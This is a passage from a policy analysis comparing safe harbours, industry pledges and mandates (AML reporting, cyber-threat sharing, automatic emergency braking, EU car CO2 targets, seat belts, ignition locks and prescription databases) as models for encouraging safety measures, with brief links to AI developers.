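In December 2018 FinCEN and four banking regulators tried to reassure banks with a joint statement on innovation. They wrote that pilot programmes which expose gaps "will not necessarily result in supervisory action". They also promised not to assume that a bank's existing process was deficient just because an AI system found something it had missed. This is a qualified promise about how officials will use their discretion. It does not bind prosecutors, and it is weaker than the safe harbour for suspicious activity reports. Legislators could encourage adoption more strongly by giving banks immunity for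 past failures that a new tool uncovers, provided the banks report them promptly.

One aim of the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 is to encourage new technology, and the October 2025 guidance reduced some routine paperwork. FinCEN says its deregulation has saved $10 billion, according to Sidley's *Evolving AML/CFT Expectations and Enforcement Priorities*. None of this shows how many banks have changed their tools, and FinCEN's annual figures cover reports and searches, not the software behind them.

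Google Cloud announced in 2023 that its AI system had found two to four times as much suspicious activity at HSBC as the previous system, with over 60% fewer alerts. Google sells the system, so the figures need some caution, but they suggest that a bank that keeps using fixed rules could miss much suspicious activity and have many more alerts to review.

Singapore's bank supervisor, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), dealt with the same obstacle by asking for better tools. A bank has less reason to fear what a new method finds if its regulator asked it to try the method than if the regulator merely promised to be understanding. Major banks' use of data analysis to detect shell companies, which exist mainly on paper, led to 236 reports in 2020 and 2,086 in 2024. According to *Singapore working towards industry-wide AI system to detect scams across banks* (Zaidi, 2026), MAS will begin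 a study early in 2027 for a shared AI system to detect scams across banks.

### Protection without a duty: cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields American firms that exchange warnings of cyberattacks. It does not require firms to share, and they do not become liable by choosing not to take part. Firms that do share must first remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

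The Act removes the legal risk of sharing but adds no penalty for staying silent, so it helps only firms that already expect to gain from sharing. Almost two thirds of the non-federal participants in the government's automated exchange left while the protection was in force. By contrast, the number of institutions registered under section 314(b) of the PATRIOT Act, which has a similar safe harbour, has stayed at roughly 7,000 since 2019.

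The bank's duty to report probably accounts for some of the difference. A bank that learns from another bank why a customer looks suspicious can write a better report and is less likely to miss one, so sharing helps it avoid a penalty. A software company that receives a warning about a hostile server has no comparable duty. The difference may also arise because registering under section 314(b) takes little effort, whereas the cyber exchange requires a technical connection, and because many firms share warnings through private groups that the government's count leaves out.

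Since the cyber law briefly lapsed in late 2025, Congress has renewed it through temporary extensions, and the current one expires in December 2026. Temporary protection is a weak basis for a sharing system because firms' lawyers have to plan for its end. Banks can use shared information to meet their reporting duty. The AI developers that exchange warnings through the Frontier Model Forum have no such duty, so a safe harbour alone may do as little for them as it did for the government's exchange.

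## Use an industry pledge: automatic emergency braking

Twenty carmakers kept a pledge to fit automatic emergency braking to nearly all their new cars in the United States. They did so although a pledge looks even weaker than a safe harbour, since it gives firms no immunity and carries no penalty. Congress later ordered a rule on the same technology, so a pledge and a mandate can be compared directly.

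Automatic emergency braking helps a driver who fails to notice that the car in front has slowed. It scans the road ahead with radar, cameras or lasers, warns the driver when a collision looks imminent, and applies the brakes if the driver does nothing. Research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a body funded by American car insurers, found that the full system halves rear-end crashes. A warning alone cuts them by nearly a third, according to the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in its first progress report on the pledge.

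### What the carmakers promised

In September 2015 NHTSA and IIHS challenged the industry to make automatic emergency braking standard. Ten carmakers agreed at first and ten more had joined by March 2016, when the pledge covered over 99% of the American market. Under the terms published in IIHS (2016), each carmaker would fit the system to nearly all its light vehicles, in practice at least 95%, by the production year starting in September 2022. Light vehicles were those weighing up to 8,500 pounds (3.9 tonnes) fully loaded. Large pickups and vans of up to 10,000 pounds had three more years. Carmakers would report progress annually but had no interim targets.

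The table shows the percentage of each carmaker's new light vehicles that had a qualifying system, for production years ending 31 August. Carmakers could stop reporting once they reached the target, so some later figures repeat earlier ones.

| Carmaker | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mercedes-Benz | 96 | 96 | 99 | 97 | 97 | 97 | 100 |
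| Audi | 73 | 87 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Volvo | 68 | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| BMW | 58 | 49 | 84 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Toyota | 56 | 90 | 92 | 97 | 97 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Subaru | 47 | 57 | 84 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Volkswagen | 36 | 69 | 92 | 98 | 98 | 95+ | 95+ |
| Honda | 30 | 61 | 86 | 94 | 96 | 93 | 100 |
| Maserati | 30 | 27 | 69 | 48 | 72 | 71 | 96 |
| Mazda | 24 | 61 | 80 | 96 | 96 | 95+ | 95+ |
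| General Motors | 20 | 24 | 29 | 47 | 58 | 73 | 98 |
| Nissan | 14 | 78 | 86 | 93 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Hyundai | 9 | 18 | 78 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Fiat Chrysler, later Stellantis | 6 | 10 | 10 | 14 | 43 | 96 | 96 |
| Kia | 5 | 13 | 59 | 75 | 89 | 94 | 100 |
| Mitsubishi | 3 | 6 | 5 | 39 | 92 | 99 | 100 |
| Ford | 2 | 6 | 65 | 91 | 96 | 98 | 98 |
| Jaguar Land Rover | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 75 | 99 |
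| Porsche | 0 | 8 | 38 | 55 | 59 | 70 | 96 |
| **Carmakers at 95% or more** | 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 20 |

Some carmakers moved quickly, with Ford going from 6% to 65% in a year, but others barely moved. In IIHS's *Four automakers meet automatic emergency braking commitments ahead of 2022 target* (2019), David Friedman of Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation that helped monitor the pledge, said General Motors, Fiat Chrysler, Mitsubishi and Jaguar Land Rover were lagging and "letting their customers down". He warned that further delay would show that a mandate was needed. General Motors mattered most because it built 2.8 million light vehicles in 2017.

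The automakers that had lagged behind caught up late. Stellantis more than doubled the share of its vehicles with automatic emergency braking in one year, according to IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022). General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati and Porsche each gained 24 to 26 percentage points in the final year, based on figures in IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023).

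These figures measure installation as reported by the carmakers, and they can understate it. IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule* (2020) explains that Jaguar Land Rover scored 0 in 2020 because it had not reported that its systems met the pledge's requirements, although most of its models had some form of automatic braking.

The pledge covered heavier vehicles but set no separate target for them, so a carmaker whose heavier models made up 4% of its output could meet the 95% target without equipping any of them. In 2023 General Motors met the overall target with automatic braking on only 6% of its heavier vehicles. Stellantis was the last carmaker to comply, in the year to August 2026, as IIHS announced on 2 December in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026).

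### The rule arrives

| Date | Pledge | Mandate |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | All twenty carmakers have signed | NHTSA believes a rule could take effect in 2025 at the earliest |
| November 2021 | Twelve carmakers have reached the target for light vehicles | Congress orders NHTSA to write a rule |
| June 2023 | Fifteen have reached it | NHTSA publishes a proposal |
| December 2023 | IIHS announces that all twenty have reached it | |
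| May 2024 | | NHTSA issues the rule, with compliance due in September 2029 |
| January 2025 | | The carmakers' association challenges the rule in court |
| November 2026 | | NHTSA proposes moving the deadline to September 2031 |
| December 2026 | IIHS announces that the heavier class has complied | |

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), which represents carmakers, challenged the rule in a federal appeals court three days before Donald Trump returned to office. The new administration asked the court to pause the case while it reviewed the rule. The case was still on hold in April 2026, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA finalises its proposal.

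Carmakers therefore met the pledge six years before they were due to comply with the rule, or eight if the deadline is postponed. In 2016 NHTSA expected the pledge to save only three years. But the rule requires much more of a car than the pledge did.

### A low bar and a high one

| | Pledge | Federal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Slower or stopped car ahead | Slow by at least 10 mph in a test at 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | Avoid touching it in tests at up to 62 mph |
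| Pedestrians | Not covered | Avoid touching a dummy |
| Darkness | Not covered | Detect pedestrians by night as well as by day |
| Speeds at which the system must work | Only the test speeds | Up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians |

A car that slows from 25 to 15 mph before hitting the car in front satisfies the pledge. The collision is milder because a car's kinetic energy is proportional to the square of its speed, so at 15 mph it has 36% of the energy it had at 25. The same car would fail under the rule, which also requires automatic braking to work at 62 mph, when a car has about six times as much energy as at 25.

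The gap matters most for fatal crashes. IIHS noted in 2022 that most pedestrian detection systems worked badly in the dark, when fatal pedestrian crashes are most common. NHTSA estimates that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year. IIHS predicted that the pledge would prevent 20,000 injuries in total by 2025. These forecasts use different baselines, so they are only roughly comparable.

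Carmakers say the rule is too strict. They wanted NHTSA to allow contact at up to about 6 mph and to let a car pass on, for example, five runs out of seven. NHTSA (2024) refused. In its 2023 tests, one car that cost less than the average new car had avoided contact at every speed and in every scenario, though not on every run of the hardest test. The carmakers' association replied that these results did not support the rule, because carmakers had designed the tested cars only to meet the 2016 pledge. This reply also suggests that a weak pledge can become the target for some engineers.

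By November 2026 NHTSA had moved towards the carmakers' view. In preliminary tests, 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The agency also asked for evidence on needless braking, which can be dangerous on a busy road. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) called the two-year delay unnecessary because the 2024 rule had given the industry more than five years to comply.

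### Would carmakers have done it anyway?

Nobody can measure the pledge's effect by comparing carmakers that signed with those that didn't, because almost all signed. Some would clearly have fitted the system without it. Tesla and Mercedes-Benz had it on more than 95% of their vehicles in the first year of reporting.

Safety ratings explain part of the rest. IIHS gives awards to cars that do well in its tests, and Consumer Reports adds points for automatic braking. The pledge did not cover pedestrians, but IIHS began testing for them in 2019 and most current systems can detect them. IIHS introduced a harder test in 2024. Between the 2023 and 2024 model years, the share of tested vehicles that avoided a stationary car on every run at 43.5 mph rose from 10% to 56%. No promise or binding rule required that improvement, although carmakers knew a rule was coming.

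The pledge probably made more difference to the companies that were lagging behind. Four very different companies all gained about 25 points in one year, just before the deadline, and customers' tastes are unlikely to have changed enough in that time to explain it. However, Congress had ordered a rule in November 2021, so some of these companies may have been preparing for that too.

### Why a threat makes a promise worth more

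Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a polluting firm that can agree to cut its pollution or wait to see whether legislators force it to. A simplified version shows the logic. Let *p* be the probability of a law if there is no agreement, *L* the cost of that law to the firm, and *V* the cost of the pledge. The firm accepts the pledge if:

***V* ≤ *p* × *L***

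Suppose a law would cost a firm 100 million and prevent 1,000 injuries, and has a 30% chance of passing. The firm's expected cost from the law is 30 million, so it will accept a pledge that costs up to that much. Waiting for the law would prevent 300 injuries on average, so the government gains from any pledge that prevents more. If the firm can prevent 350 injuries for 25 million by choosing its own methods, both sides prefer the pledge. If the chance of a law rises to 80%, the firm will accept a pledge that costs up to 80 million, and the government can hold out for at least 800 injuries prevented. With no chance of a law, the firm will promise only what it would have done anyway.

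In Segerson and Miceli's model, an agreement that benefits both sides always exists when there is only one firm, but how much the firm agrees to do depends on how likely legislation is. The braking pledge fits this reasonably well. NHTSA thought a rule was at least nine years away, and the carmakers agreed to a standard that many of their systems soon exceeded. Another reason for the low standard is that the technology was newer then.

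In an industry with many firms, a firm can also free-ride. If the others' promises are enough to prevent a law, a firm that stays out avoids both the law and the cost of taking part. Segerson and Miceli found that this can make an agreement less likely, but it need not prevent one. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that some firms still gain by taking part even when the whole industry has a single target. The braking pledge largely avoided the problem by giving each carmaker its own target.

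A government may also accept a pledge because it has no better option. Lyon (2000) argues in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* that voluntary agreements may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out a tax. In that case, firms know the government has little to threaten them with.

### A pledge that failed

In the late 1990s European, Japanese and Korean carmakers promised the European Commission that they would cut the carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to an average of 140 grams per kilometre. The Europeans had until 2008 and the others until 2009. The carmakers made the promise to avoid EU legislation, according to IEMA's *Carmakers under pressure to speed up CO2 cuts* (2005). The promise seemed to work at first, and by 2003 the average new car emitted almost 12% less carbon dioxide than in 1995.

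The carmakers then fell behind. The average for European cars sold in 2005 was 162 grams, and none of the three industry associations reached 140 on time, according to DieselNet's *EU*. Even after a 5% fall in 2009, partly due to the recession, the average for all new cars in the EU was still 145.7. The EU replaced the pledge with binding limits that year.

The ACEA pledge also had a deadline and a numerical target, backed by a threat of legislation, but the target applied to whole associations of carmakers. WRI's *Transparency Issues with ACEA Agreement* points out that the costs would probably fall unevenly on the companies, and that the public could not see how they were divided. Nobody could single out a company that was falling behind, as Consumer Reports did with General Motors. The result also depended on which cars people bought, whereas a carmaker can fit automatic emergency braking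 to every car it builds.

The threat also weakened. As the deadline approached, the Commission was preparing a law, and campaigners quoted in DW's *EU Climate Goals Cut* accused it of rewarding the industry's failure with a softer target. The industry commissioner, Günther Verheugen, rejected this and called the plan the most ambitious of its kind in the world. Firms have less reason to keep a promise if they expect a lenient law when they break it.

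### How long a mandate takes

American carmakers had reason to doubt that a braking rule would come soon. The US Government Accountability Office found in *Traffic Safety* (2022) that NHTSA had completed only 6 of 22 rules that Congress ordered in laws passed in 2012 and 2015. All six were late, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026).

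NHTSA's own count is higher because it includes more orders. By December 2024 the agency had completed 38 of the 57 rules that Congress ordered in 2012, 2015 and 2021, according to its *Rulemaking Status Report* (2024). It had also sped up, issuing 37 final rules of all kinds in three years, helped by extra funding. Its staff then fell from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026.

NHTSA gives a reason for each delay, most often the need for research or the demands of work on other rules. Congress is partly to blame. It ordered a tyre-pressure warning that owners could reset after changing their tyres but that nobody could reset to hide a soft tyre, and the agency was still working out how to do both. Industry opposition is another cause, according to the News Tribune's *At least 13 auto safety rules are years overdue*.

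Automatic braking for heavy trucks has had neither a pledge nor a finished rule. The 2016 pledge covered only vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. In 2021 Congress gave NHTSA two years to write a rule for heavier vehicles, and the agency proposed one in 2023. In July 2026 it was still planning to publish a revised proposal, according to Safety and Health Magazine's *New requirements for automatic braking and electronic logging* (2026).

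NHTSA finished the rule for cars comparatively quickly, two and a half years after Congress ordered it, and most of the wait since then is to give carmakers time to meet a demanding standard. The law allowed NHTSA to phase in its requirements. Nearly every new car already met the pledge's standard, so NHTSA could have made that standard binding almost at once and left the harder tests until 2029. That would have bound new manufacturers and stopped existing ones from slipping back, as Maserati did in 2020, when the share of its cars with automatic emergency braking fell from 69% to 48%.

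Slow rulemaking makes a pledge more attractive to a government but gives firms less reason to offer a strong one. A legislator who wants a strong pledge could first pass a law requiring the technology, to take effect on a set date unless enough firms have already complied.

### What made this pledge work

Four features of the braking pledge helped, and a legislator can check for them in advance:

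- **Few firms.** Twenty companies made almost all the cars, so NHTSA and IIHS could negotiate with each of them and a refusal would have been obvious.
- **A countable result.** A car either has a qualifying system or it doesn't. An AI company's promise to test its models thoroughly gives outsiders nothing so simple to count.
- **An outside body that published scores.** IIHS named every carmaker each year. Its funders are insurers, who pay for crashes and so have a lasting interest in the results.
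- **A date.** General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Mitsubishi and Stellantis made most of their progress in the last three years, so without a deadline they might have waited longer.

Carmakers also had a commercial reason to keep the pledge, because automatic emergency braking protects the person who buys the car. A pledge to protect strangers, such as the one on carbon dioxide, lacks that incentive and needs a stronger threat behind it.

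Finally, automatic braking works without any action by the driver, so a car that has it will normally use it. If drivers had to turn it on, as they have to fasten a seat belt, the number of equipped cars would have been a much poorer guide to safety.

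## Require use, not only supply: seat belts and alcohol ignition locks

By 1968 American carmakers had to fit seat belts in the front seats of all new cars, according to the National Academies' *The Impact of Legislation, Enforcement, and Sanctions on Safety Belt Use* (2007). In 1984 only about 14% of people wore them. States then began requiring people to wear them, and by 1987 about 42% did. Both figures come from observers' counts in 19 cities, reported in the Transportation Research Board's *Overview of NHTSA Passenger Car Campaign*.

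### Persuasion, devices and laws

Before the state laws, governments and carmakers spent years trying to persuade people to wear seat belts. An industry group spent nearly $1 million on advertising in south-east Michigan in the late 1970s, and from 1981 NHTSA enlisted employers, doctors and civic groups across the country. The table compares the results of these campaigns with those of devices and laws, using the same history and the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004).

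| What changed | Where and when | Share wearing belts |
|---|---|---|
| Paid advertising | South-east Michigan, late 1970s | Up 4 to 5 percentage points |
| Outreach through employers, doctors and civic groups | US, 1981 to 1984 | 11% to 14% |
| Buzzer and light | 1973 cars, against 1972 cars with no reminder | 28% against 23% |
| Starter interlock | 1974 cars, against 1973 cars with a buzzer | 59% against 28% |
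| Reminder lasting 4 to 8 seconds | Rental cars in Phoenix, mid-1970s | 13.1% against 12.8% without it |
| Laws requiring use | Australia, 1970s | Just over 20% to about 75% |
| Laws requiring use | US, 1984 to 1987 | 14% to 42% |
| Visible police enforcement of such a law | Elmira, New York, 1980s | 49% to 77% |

The surveys used different methods, so small differences between rows mean little, but the gap in belt use between persuasion and law is too wide for those methods to explain. The starter interlock also had a large effect, but Congress banned the requirement the year after it took effect.

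### The starter interlock of 1973 and 1974

NHTSA preferred devices that needed no action from the driver, chiefly the airbag. From January 1972 it let carmakers choose either automatic protection or a buzzer and light that ran for at least a minute if anyone in front was unbelted. Almost all carmakers chose the buzzer. Drivers silenced it by fastening the belt once and tucking it behind the seat, or by knotting the belt so that it couldn't retract.

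When airbags fell behind schedule, NHTSA required a starter interlock on every 1974 model as a stopgap. The car started only if the driver sat down first and then latched the belt or pulled it out by more than four inches. This order was supposed to stop drivers from fooling the system by knotting the belt or tucking it in.

NHTSA had paid for only one study beforehand, using rental cars. People wore belts on 23% of trips in cars with no reminder, about 50% in cars with buzzers and 56% in cars with the interlock, but the difference between the interlock and the buzzers was not statistically significant. The study was a poor guide to what owners would do, because people seldom tamper with rental cars. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car.

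The seat belt interlock raised belt use at first. One study found 59% use in 1974 cars, and an NHTSA count in 19 cities found 67%, against 28% in 1973 cars. Use then fell as owners disconnected the device or found ways round it. The sensors could detect that someone had pulled out a belt, but not whether it was across the driver's chest.

The interlock also annoyed people who only wanted to idle the car or move it slowly, since they could not start it unbelted. In 1974 Congress prohibited NHTSA from requiring interlocks or continuous buzzers, and withdrew a programme that rewarded states for passing belt laws. NHTSA replaced the interlock with a reminder lasting 4 to 8 seconds. The Transportation Research Board could find no evidence for that length, and the Phoenix test found that the reminder made no significant difference. It was still the federal standard thirty years later. NHTSA issued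 a stronger rule, covering front and rear seats, only in early 2025. The agency postponed compliance to September 2028 after carmakers asked for more time, according to the law firm Covington (2026).

Users' resistance therefore did more damage than the tampering alone. NHTSA lost both the interlock and the continuous buzzer, a milder tool that might have helped for decades. This happened partly because every carmaker had to fit the interlock. Buyers who hated it could not switch to a rival's new car, so they complained to Congress. An industry-wide mandate spares firms the cost of moving first, but it directs customers' anger at the legislature.

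The duty also fell entirely on carmakers, who had to install the interlock, while no state law yet required anyone to wear a belt. A legislator who relies on a device to force people's behaviour needs either a device that they can't easily disable or a separate rule for those who disable it. It also helps to test the device on people's own property before making it universal. The Phoenix researchers found that the best reminder was a light that stayed on until the driver buckled up, combined with a check that the driver had sat down before buckling. This reminds drivers to wear a belt without preventing them from driving.

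### Why carmakers campaigned for belt laws

In 1984 Elizabeth Dole, the US transportation secretary, ordered carmakers to start fitting automatic protection in 1987 models and to have it in all cars by the 1990 models. The requirement might be dropped if states with belt laws covered two thirds of the population by April 1989.

Carmakers now had a reason to want laws requiring their customers to wear seat belts. They funded a lobbying group, Traffic Safety Now, which was the main force behind nearly every state belt law after New York passed the first one. Thirty-one states passed belt laws between 1984 and 1987. By 1992 such laws covered 93% of Americans, but the states had not met Dole's condition in time, so carmakers still had to provide automatic protection.

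Carmakers first responded with the automatic belt. In the most popular design, a motor moved the shoulder belt along the roof into place, but the occupant still had to fasten a separate lap belt. People who forgot the lap belt could slide under the shoulder belt in a crash. Carmakers then turned to airbags and brought back the ordinary belt.

Dole's order worked much like the conditional law suggested for industry pledges, and it got states to pass laws. But if the states had met its condition, the country might have lost a measure that protects people whether or not they cooperate. A legislator who offers firms a way out of a duty should check that the alternative is at least as good.

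### Belt use today

In 2025, 91.3% of people in front seats in the United States wore seat belts in daylight, according to NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026). In 35 states and the District of Columbia, police can stop a driver just for being unbelted, a rule called primary enforcement. Almost all the other states have secondary enforcement, which lets police issue a seat belt ticket only after stopping the car for another offence.

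New Hampshire requires seat belts only for people under 18. In 2024, 78.2% of people there wore them, against 91.2% nationally, according to the National Safety Council, a safety charity. The state's rate was 70.7% in 2019, the lowest of any state, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Seat Belt Use in 2019*. Its 2024 rate was higher than the national rate in 2002, even without a law covering adults. Habits formed elsewhere, better belts and years of publicity have probably all helped. So requiring people to wear belts can establish a habit that later spreads to people the law doesn't cover, though New Hampshire is still 13 points below the national rate.

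The gap between the two kinds of enforcement has shrunk too. In 2002 states with primary enforcement had 80% belt use and the rest 69%. In 2025 the figures were 91.9% and 88.7%.

People who still don't wear seat belts are unusually dangerous drivers or ride with them. In 2024 about 9% of people in front seats were unbelted, but they made up 39.7% of front-seat deaths in daytime. Belts cut the risk of death in a car by about 45%. If that were the only difference, unbelted people would make up about 15% of the deaths. To reach 39.7%, they must also have been in potentially fatal crashes almost four times as often as belted people. The 91% rate of use therefore overstates how much of the danger belts cover.

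### How researchers estimate the effect of a law

As in Miller and Tucker's hospital study, researchers compare states that changed their law with states that did not, a method economists call difference-in-differences. Suppose two states each have 1,000 road deaths a year. If deaths fall by 100 in the state that passes a belt law and by 40 in the other, the law's estimated effect is 60 fewer deaths.

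| Study | Comparison | Estimated cut in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Wagenaar and colleagues (1988) | First eight states with laws, against neighbours without | 9.9% in front seats with primary enforcement, 6.8% with secondary |
| Winnicki (1995) | Belt use among people killed, 1983 to 1994 | 12.6% from a belt law, and a further 5.9% from primary enforcement |
| Cohen and Einav (2003) | All states, 1983 to 1997 | 5.9% of vehicle occupants' deaths with primary enforcement, 4.0% with secondary |
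| Anderson and colleagues (2022) | All states, 1983 to 2019 | 5% to 9% with primary enforcement; up to about 4% with secondary, but no clear effect under one method |

Wagenaar and colleagues used the simplest form of the comparison. *Safety Belt Use Laws* (Winnicki, 1995), a study for NHTSA, started from police records of whether the people killed had worn belts. Survivors are a poor source because some falsely say they wore a belt so that they won't be fined.

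The dead are not typical, however, since belts save many of the people who wear them. Winnicki corrected for this with a formula. If *u* is the share of the dead who wore belts, and belts prevent 45% of deaths, the share of everyone in potentially fatal crashes who wore them is:

**(*u* / 0.55) / (*u* / 0.55 + 1 − *u*)**

If 30% of the dead wore belts, for example, each belted death represents 1 / 0.55, or about 1.8, belted people in such crashes, and the corrected rate of belt use is about 44%. Winnicki estimated that belt laws saved 2,838 adults in 1993 and that primary enforcement in the remaining states would have saved another 880.

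Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, separately estimated how much a law raised belt use and how many deaths the extra use prevented, two steps that other researchers had combined. They found that secondary enforcement raised use by about 11 percentage points and primary enforcement by about 22. They estimated that each additional point nationwide saved about 136 lives a year.

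Measuring how seat belt use affects deaths is difficult because people buckle up more when driving is dangerous. A simple comparison of belt use with deaths can therefore make belts seem useless or even harmful. Cohen and Einav avoided this problem by using only the changes in belt use that the laws caused.

They estimate that raising national use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, fewer than the 5,536 the federal government expected. Part of the difference may be that cautious drivers, who crash less, are more likely to obey a belt law. Young people seem to be an exception to this pattern. Carpenter and Stehr (2007), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seatbelt Laws on Seatbelt Use, Motor Vehicle Fatalities*, found that the laws had larger effects on young people who drank, the group most likely to crash, and reduced deaths among young people by 8%.

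### What could mislead these comparisons

A state that requires seat belts may also be cracking down on drunk driving, so comparing it with other states would credit the belt law with the effects of both. One check is whether deaths were already falling faster in the states that were about to act. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) found almost no difference in trend before primary enforcement began and a drop in deaths in the year it took effect.

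A subtler error arises when states pass laws at different times. Suppose one state's law cuts deaths by 4% at first and by 8% once police enforce it fully. If a second state's new law cuts its deaths by 4% just as the first state's deaths fall by the extra 4%, comparing the two shows no effect. Anderson and colleagues repeated their analysis, comparing each state only with states that never had the law in question. The estimate for primary enforcement barely changed, while the one for secondary enforcement fell almost to zero.

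The benefit of moving from secondary to primary enforcement is less certain. In *Motor Vehicle Safety*, a review of earlier research, Kazaleh, Meschia and Crandall (2025) cite a 14% rise in belt use and an 8% fall in deaths after such changes. Anderson and colleagues found that the extra effect on deaths was small and not statistically significant in their main analysis. Both results could be right if belt use was already rising in the states that moved late. The evidence is strongest for passing a primary enforcement law where there was no belt law before.

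The amount of enforcement also matters. Repeated waves of visible enforcement in the 1990s raised belt use by 16 to 17 points in states with primary enforcement and 5 to 6 points in the others. Under a secondary law, police can do little about an unbelted driver who breaks no other rule.

### Do protected drivers take more risks?

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that safety devices lead people to drive less carefully. A belt makes a crash less dangerous for the driver, who can then go faster at the same personal risk. If so, belts would save some drivers but lead to more deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, and a law requiring belt use could increase total deaths.

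The theory predicts that deaths outside the car should rise when belt use does. Some earlier studies found such a rise. Cohen and Einav reproduced some of those results, but the effect lost statistical significance once they accounted for people buckling up in dangerous conditions. Anderson and colleagues, with 22 more years of data, also found no clear effect in their main analysis. Deaths outside the car did rise in a few versions of the analysis, including some that gave populous states more weight.

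A small rise in deaths outside cars could still escape notice, partly because far fewer people die outside cars than in them. In the years Cohen and Einav studied, about 35,000 vehicle occupants and 5,000 others died each year. Cutting occupants' deaths by 5% to 9% would save 1,750 to 3,150 lives a year, so deaths among the others would have to rise by 35% to 63% to cancel it out. Nothing in these studies suggests a rise of that size. Peltzman's argument is a good reason to count harm to outsiders when judging a safety measure, but not a good reason to reject belt laws.

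### Alcohol ignition locks

An ignition lock requires the driver to breathe into a device before the car will start. American courts use it for people convicted of drunk driving, and states have tried both offering it and requiring it.

When courts let offenders choose between an ignition lock and losing their licence, fewer than 10% chose the lock, according to *Court Procedures for Handling Intoxicated Drivers* (Voas and Fisher, 2001). The lock would have let them keep driving legally when sober, but between half and three quarters of suspended drivers admitted to driving anyway. Many offenders were therefore choosing between a lock that worked and a suspension they could ignore. A voluntary measure does badly when the alternative is a poorly enforced rule.

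Alcohol ignition locks cut repeat offences by 50% to 90% while installed, but the benefit disappeared once they were removed. These figures may overstate the effect, because the few offenders who accept a lock are probably more willing to change than those who refuse.

A duty also fails if it relies on the offender to carry it out. In 1988 Minnesota ordered repeat offenders to hand in their licence plates, and fewer than 5% did. Repeat offences fell when police officers and state officials began to take the plates.

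Some states that later made locks compulsory required them only for repeat offenders or other high-risk groups, while others required them for everyone convicted of drunk driving. *Impact of State Ignition Interlock Laws on Alcohol-Involved Crash Deaths in the United States* (Kaufman and Wiebe, 2016) compared 18 states that covered all offenders with 32 that had weaker rules. The states that covered all offenders had 4.7 alcohol-related crash deaths per 100,000 people a year, 15% fewer than the 5.5 in the other states. The difference became apparent three years after the laws began.

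In *Ignition Interlock Laws*, McGinty and colleagues (2017) found a smaller effect over a longer period. Laws covering all offenders were associated with 7% fewer fatal crashes involving a driver over the legal alcohol limit. Laws covering only some offenders, such as repeat offenders, showed signs of a benefit only after two years.

The narrower laws miss most of the people who cause these crashes. Only 11% of drinking drivers in fatal crashes had been convicted of drunk driving in the previous three years, and a little over 30% in the previous seven to ten. A law limited to repeat offenders reaches even fewer because it requires two convictions. Even a law requiring locks for everyone convicted can't stop the majority who have never been caught, so 15% looks close to the most such a law could achieve. Some of that may come from people who drink less before driving because they fear the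 lock.

### Prescription databases

Almost every US state runs a database that records patients' prescriptions for controlled drugs, such as opioid painkillers. A doctor who checks it can see whether a patient has been getting prescriptions for the same drug from several other doctors. At first, states gave doctors access but did not require them to check, and few did.

In 2012, Kentucky made it compulsory to check the state's prescription drug monitoring program. Searches rose from 811,000 in 2011 to about 2.7 million in 2012 (Gunadi and Shi 2023, *Prescription drug monitoring programs use mandates and prescription stimulant and depressant quantities*). The increases were similar in Tennessee, New York and Ohio after those states passed such laws.

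Thomas Buchmueller and Colleen Carey (2018) tested whether the extra searches changed what patients received. They studied Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, and compared states over time, as the belt researchers did. Where doctors had to check the database, the share of patients with opioid prescriptions from five or more doctors fell by 8%. Databases without that duty had no detectable effect. The effect was stronger where doctors had to check in most cases than where they had to check only when suspicious, which leaves out patients who manage to seem genuine.

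Gunadi and Shi found a similar pattern for other drugs. Laws that required a check for a wide range of controlled drugs cut the quantity of prescription amphetamine by about 6%, while laws limited to opioids or a class of sedatives had no clear effect on it. The broader laws did not reduce the quantity of every drug they examined, so the result is only suggestive.

Patients can cross a state border to find a doctor, which could make a law look more effective in its own state than it is nationally. Fewer prescriptions can also mean worse care. One study that Gunadi and Shi cite found that compulsory checks cut opioids by 11% to 15% for people with sickle cell disease or cancer that had spread to the bone. Many of those patients have severe pain and a good reason to take the drugs. Some doctors may have prescribed less to avoid the trouble of checking, and a count of suspicious patients leaves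 out that harm.

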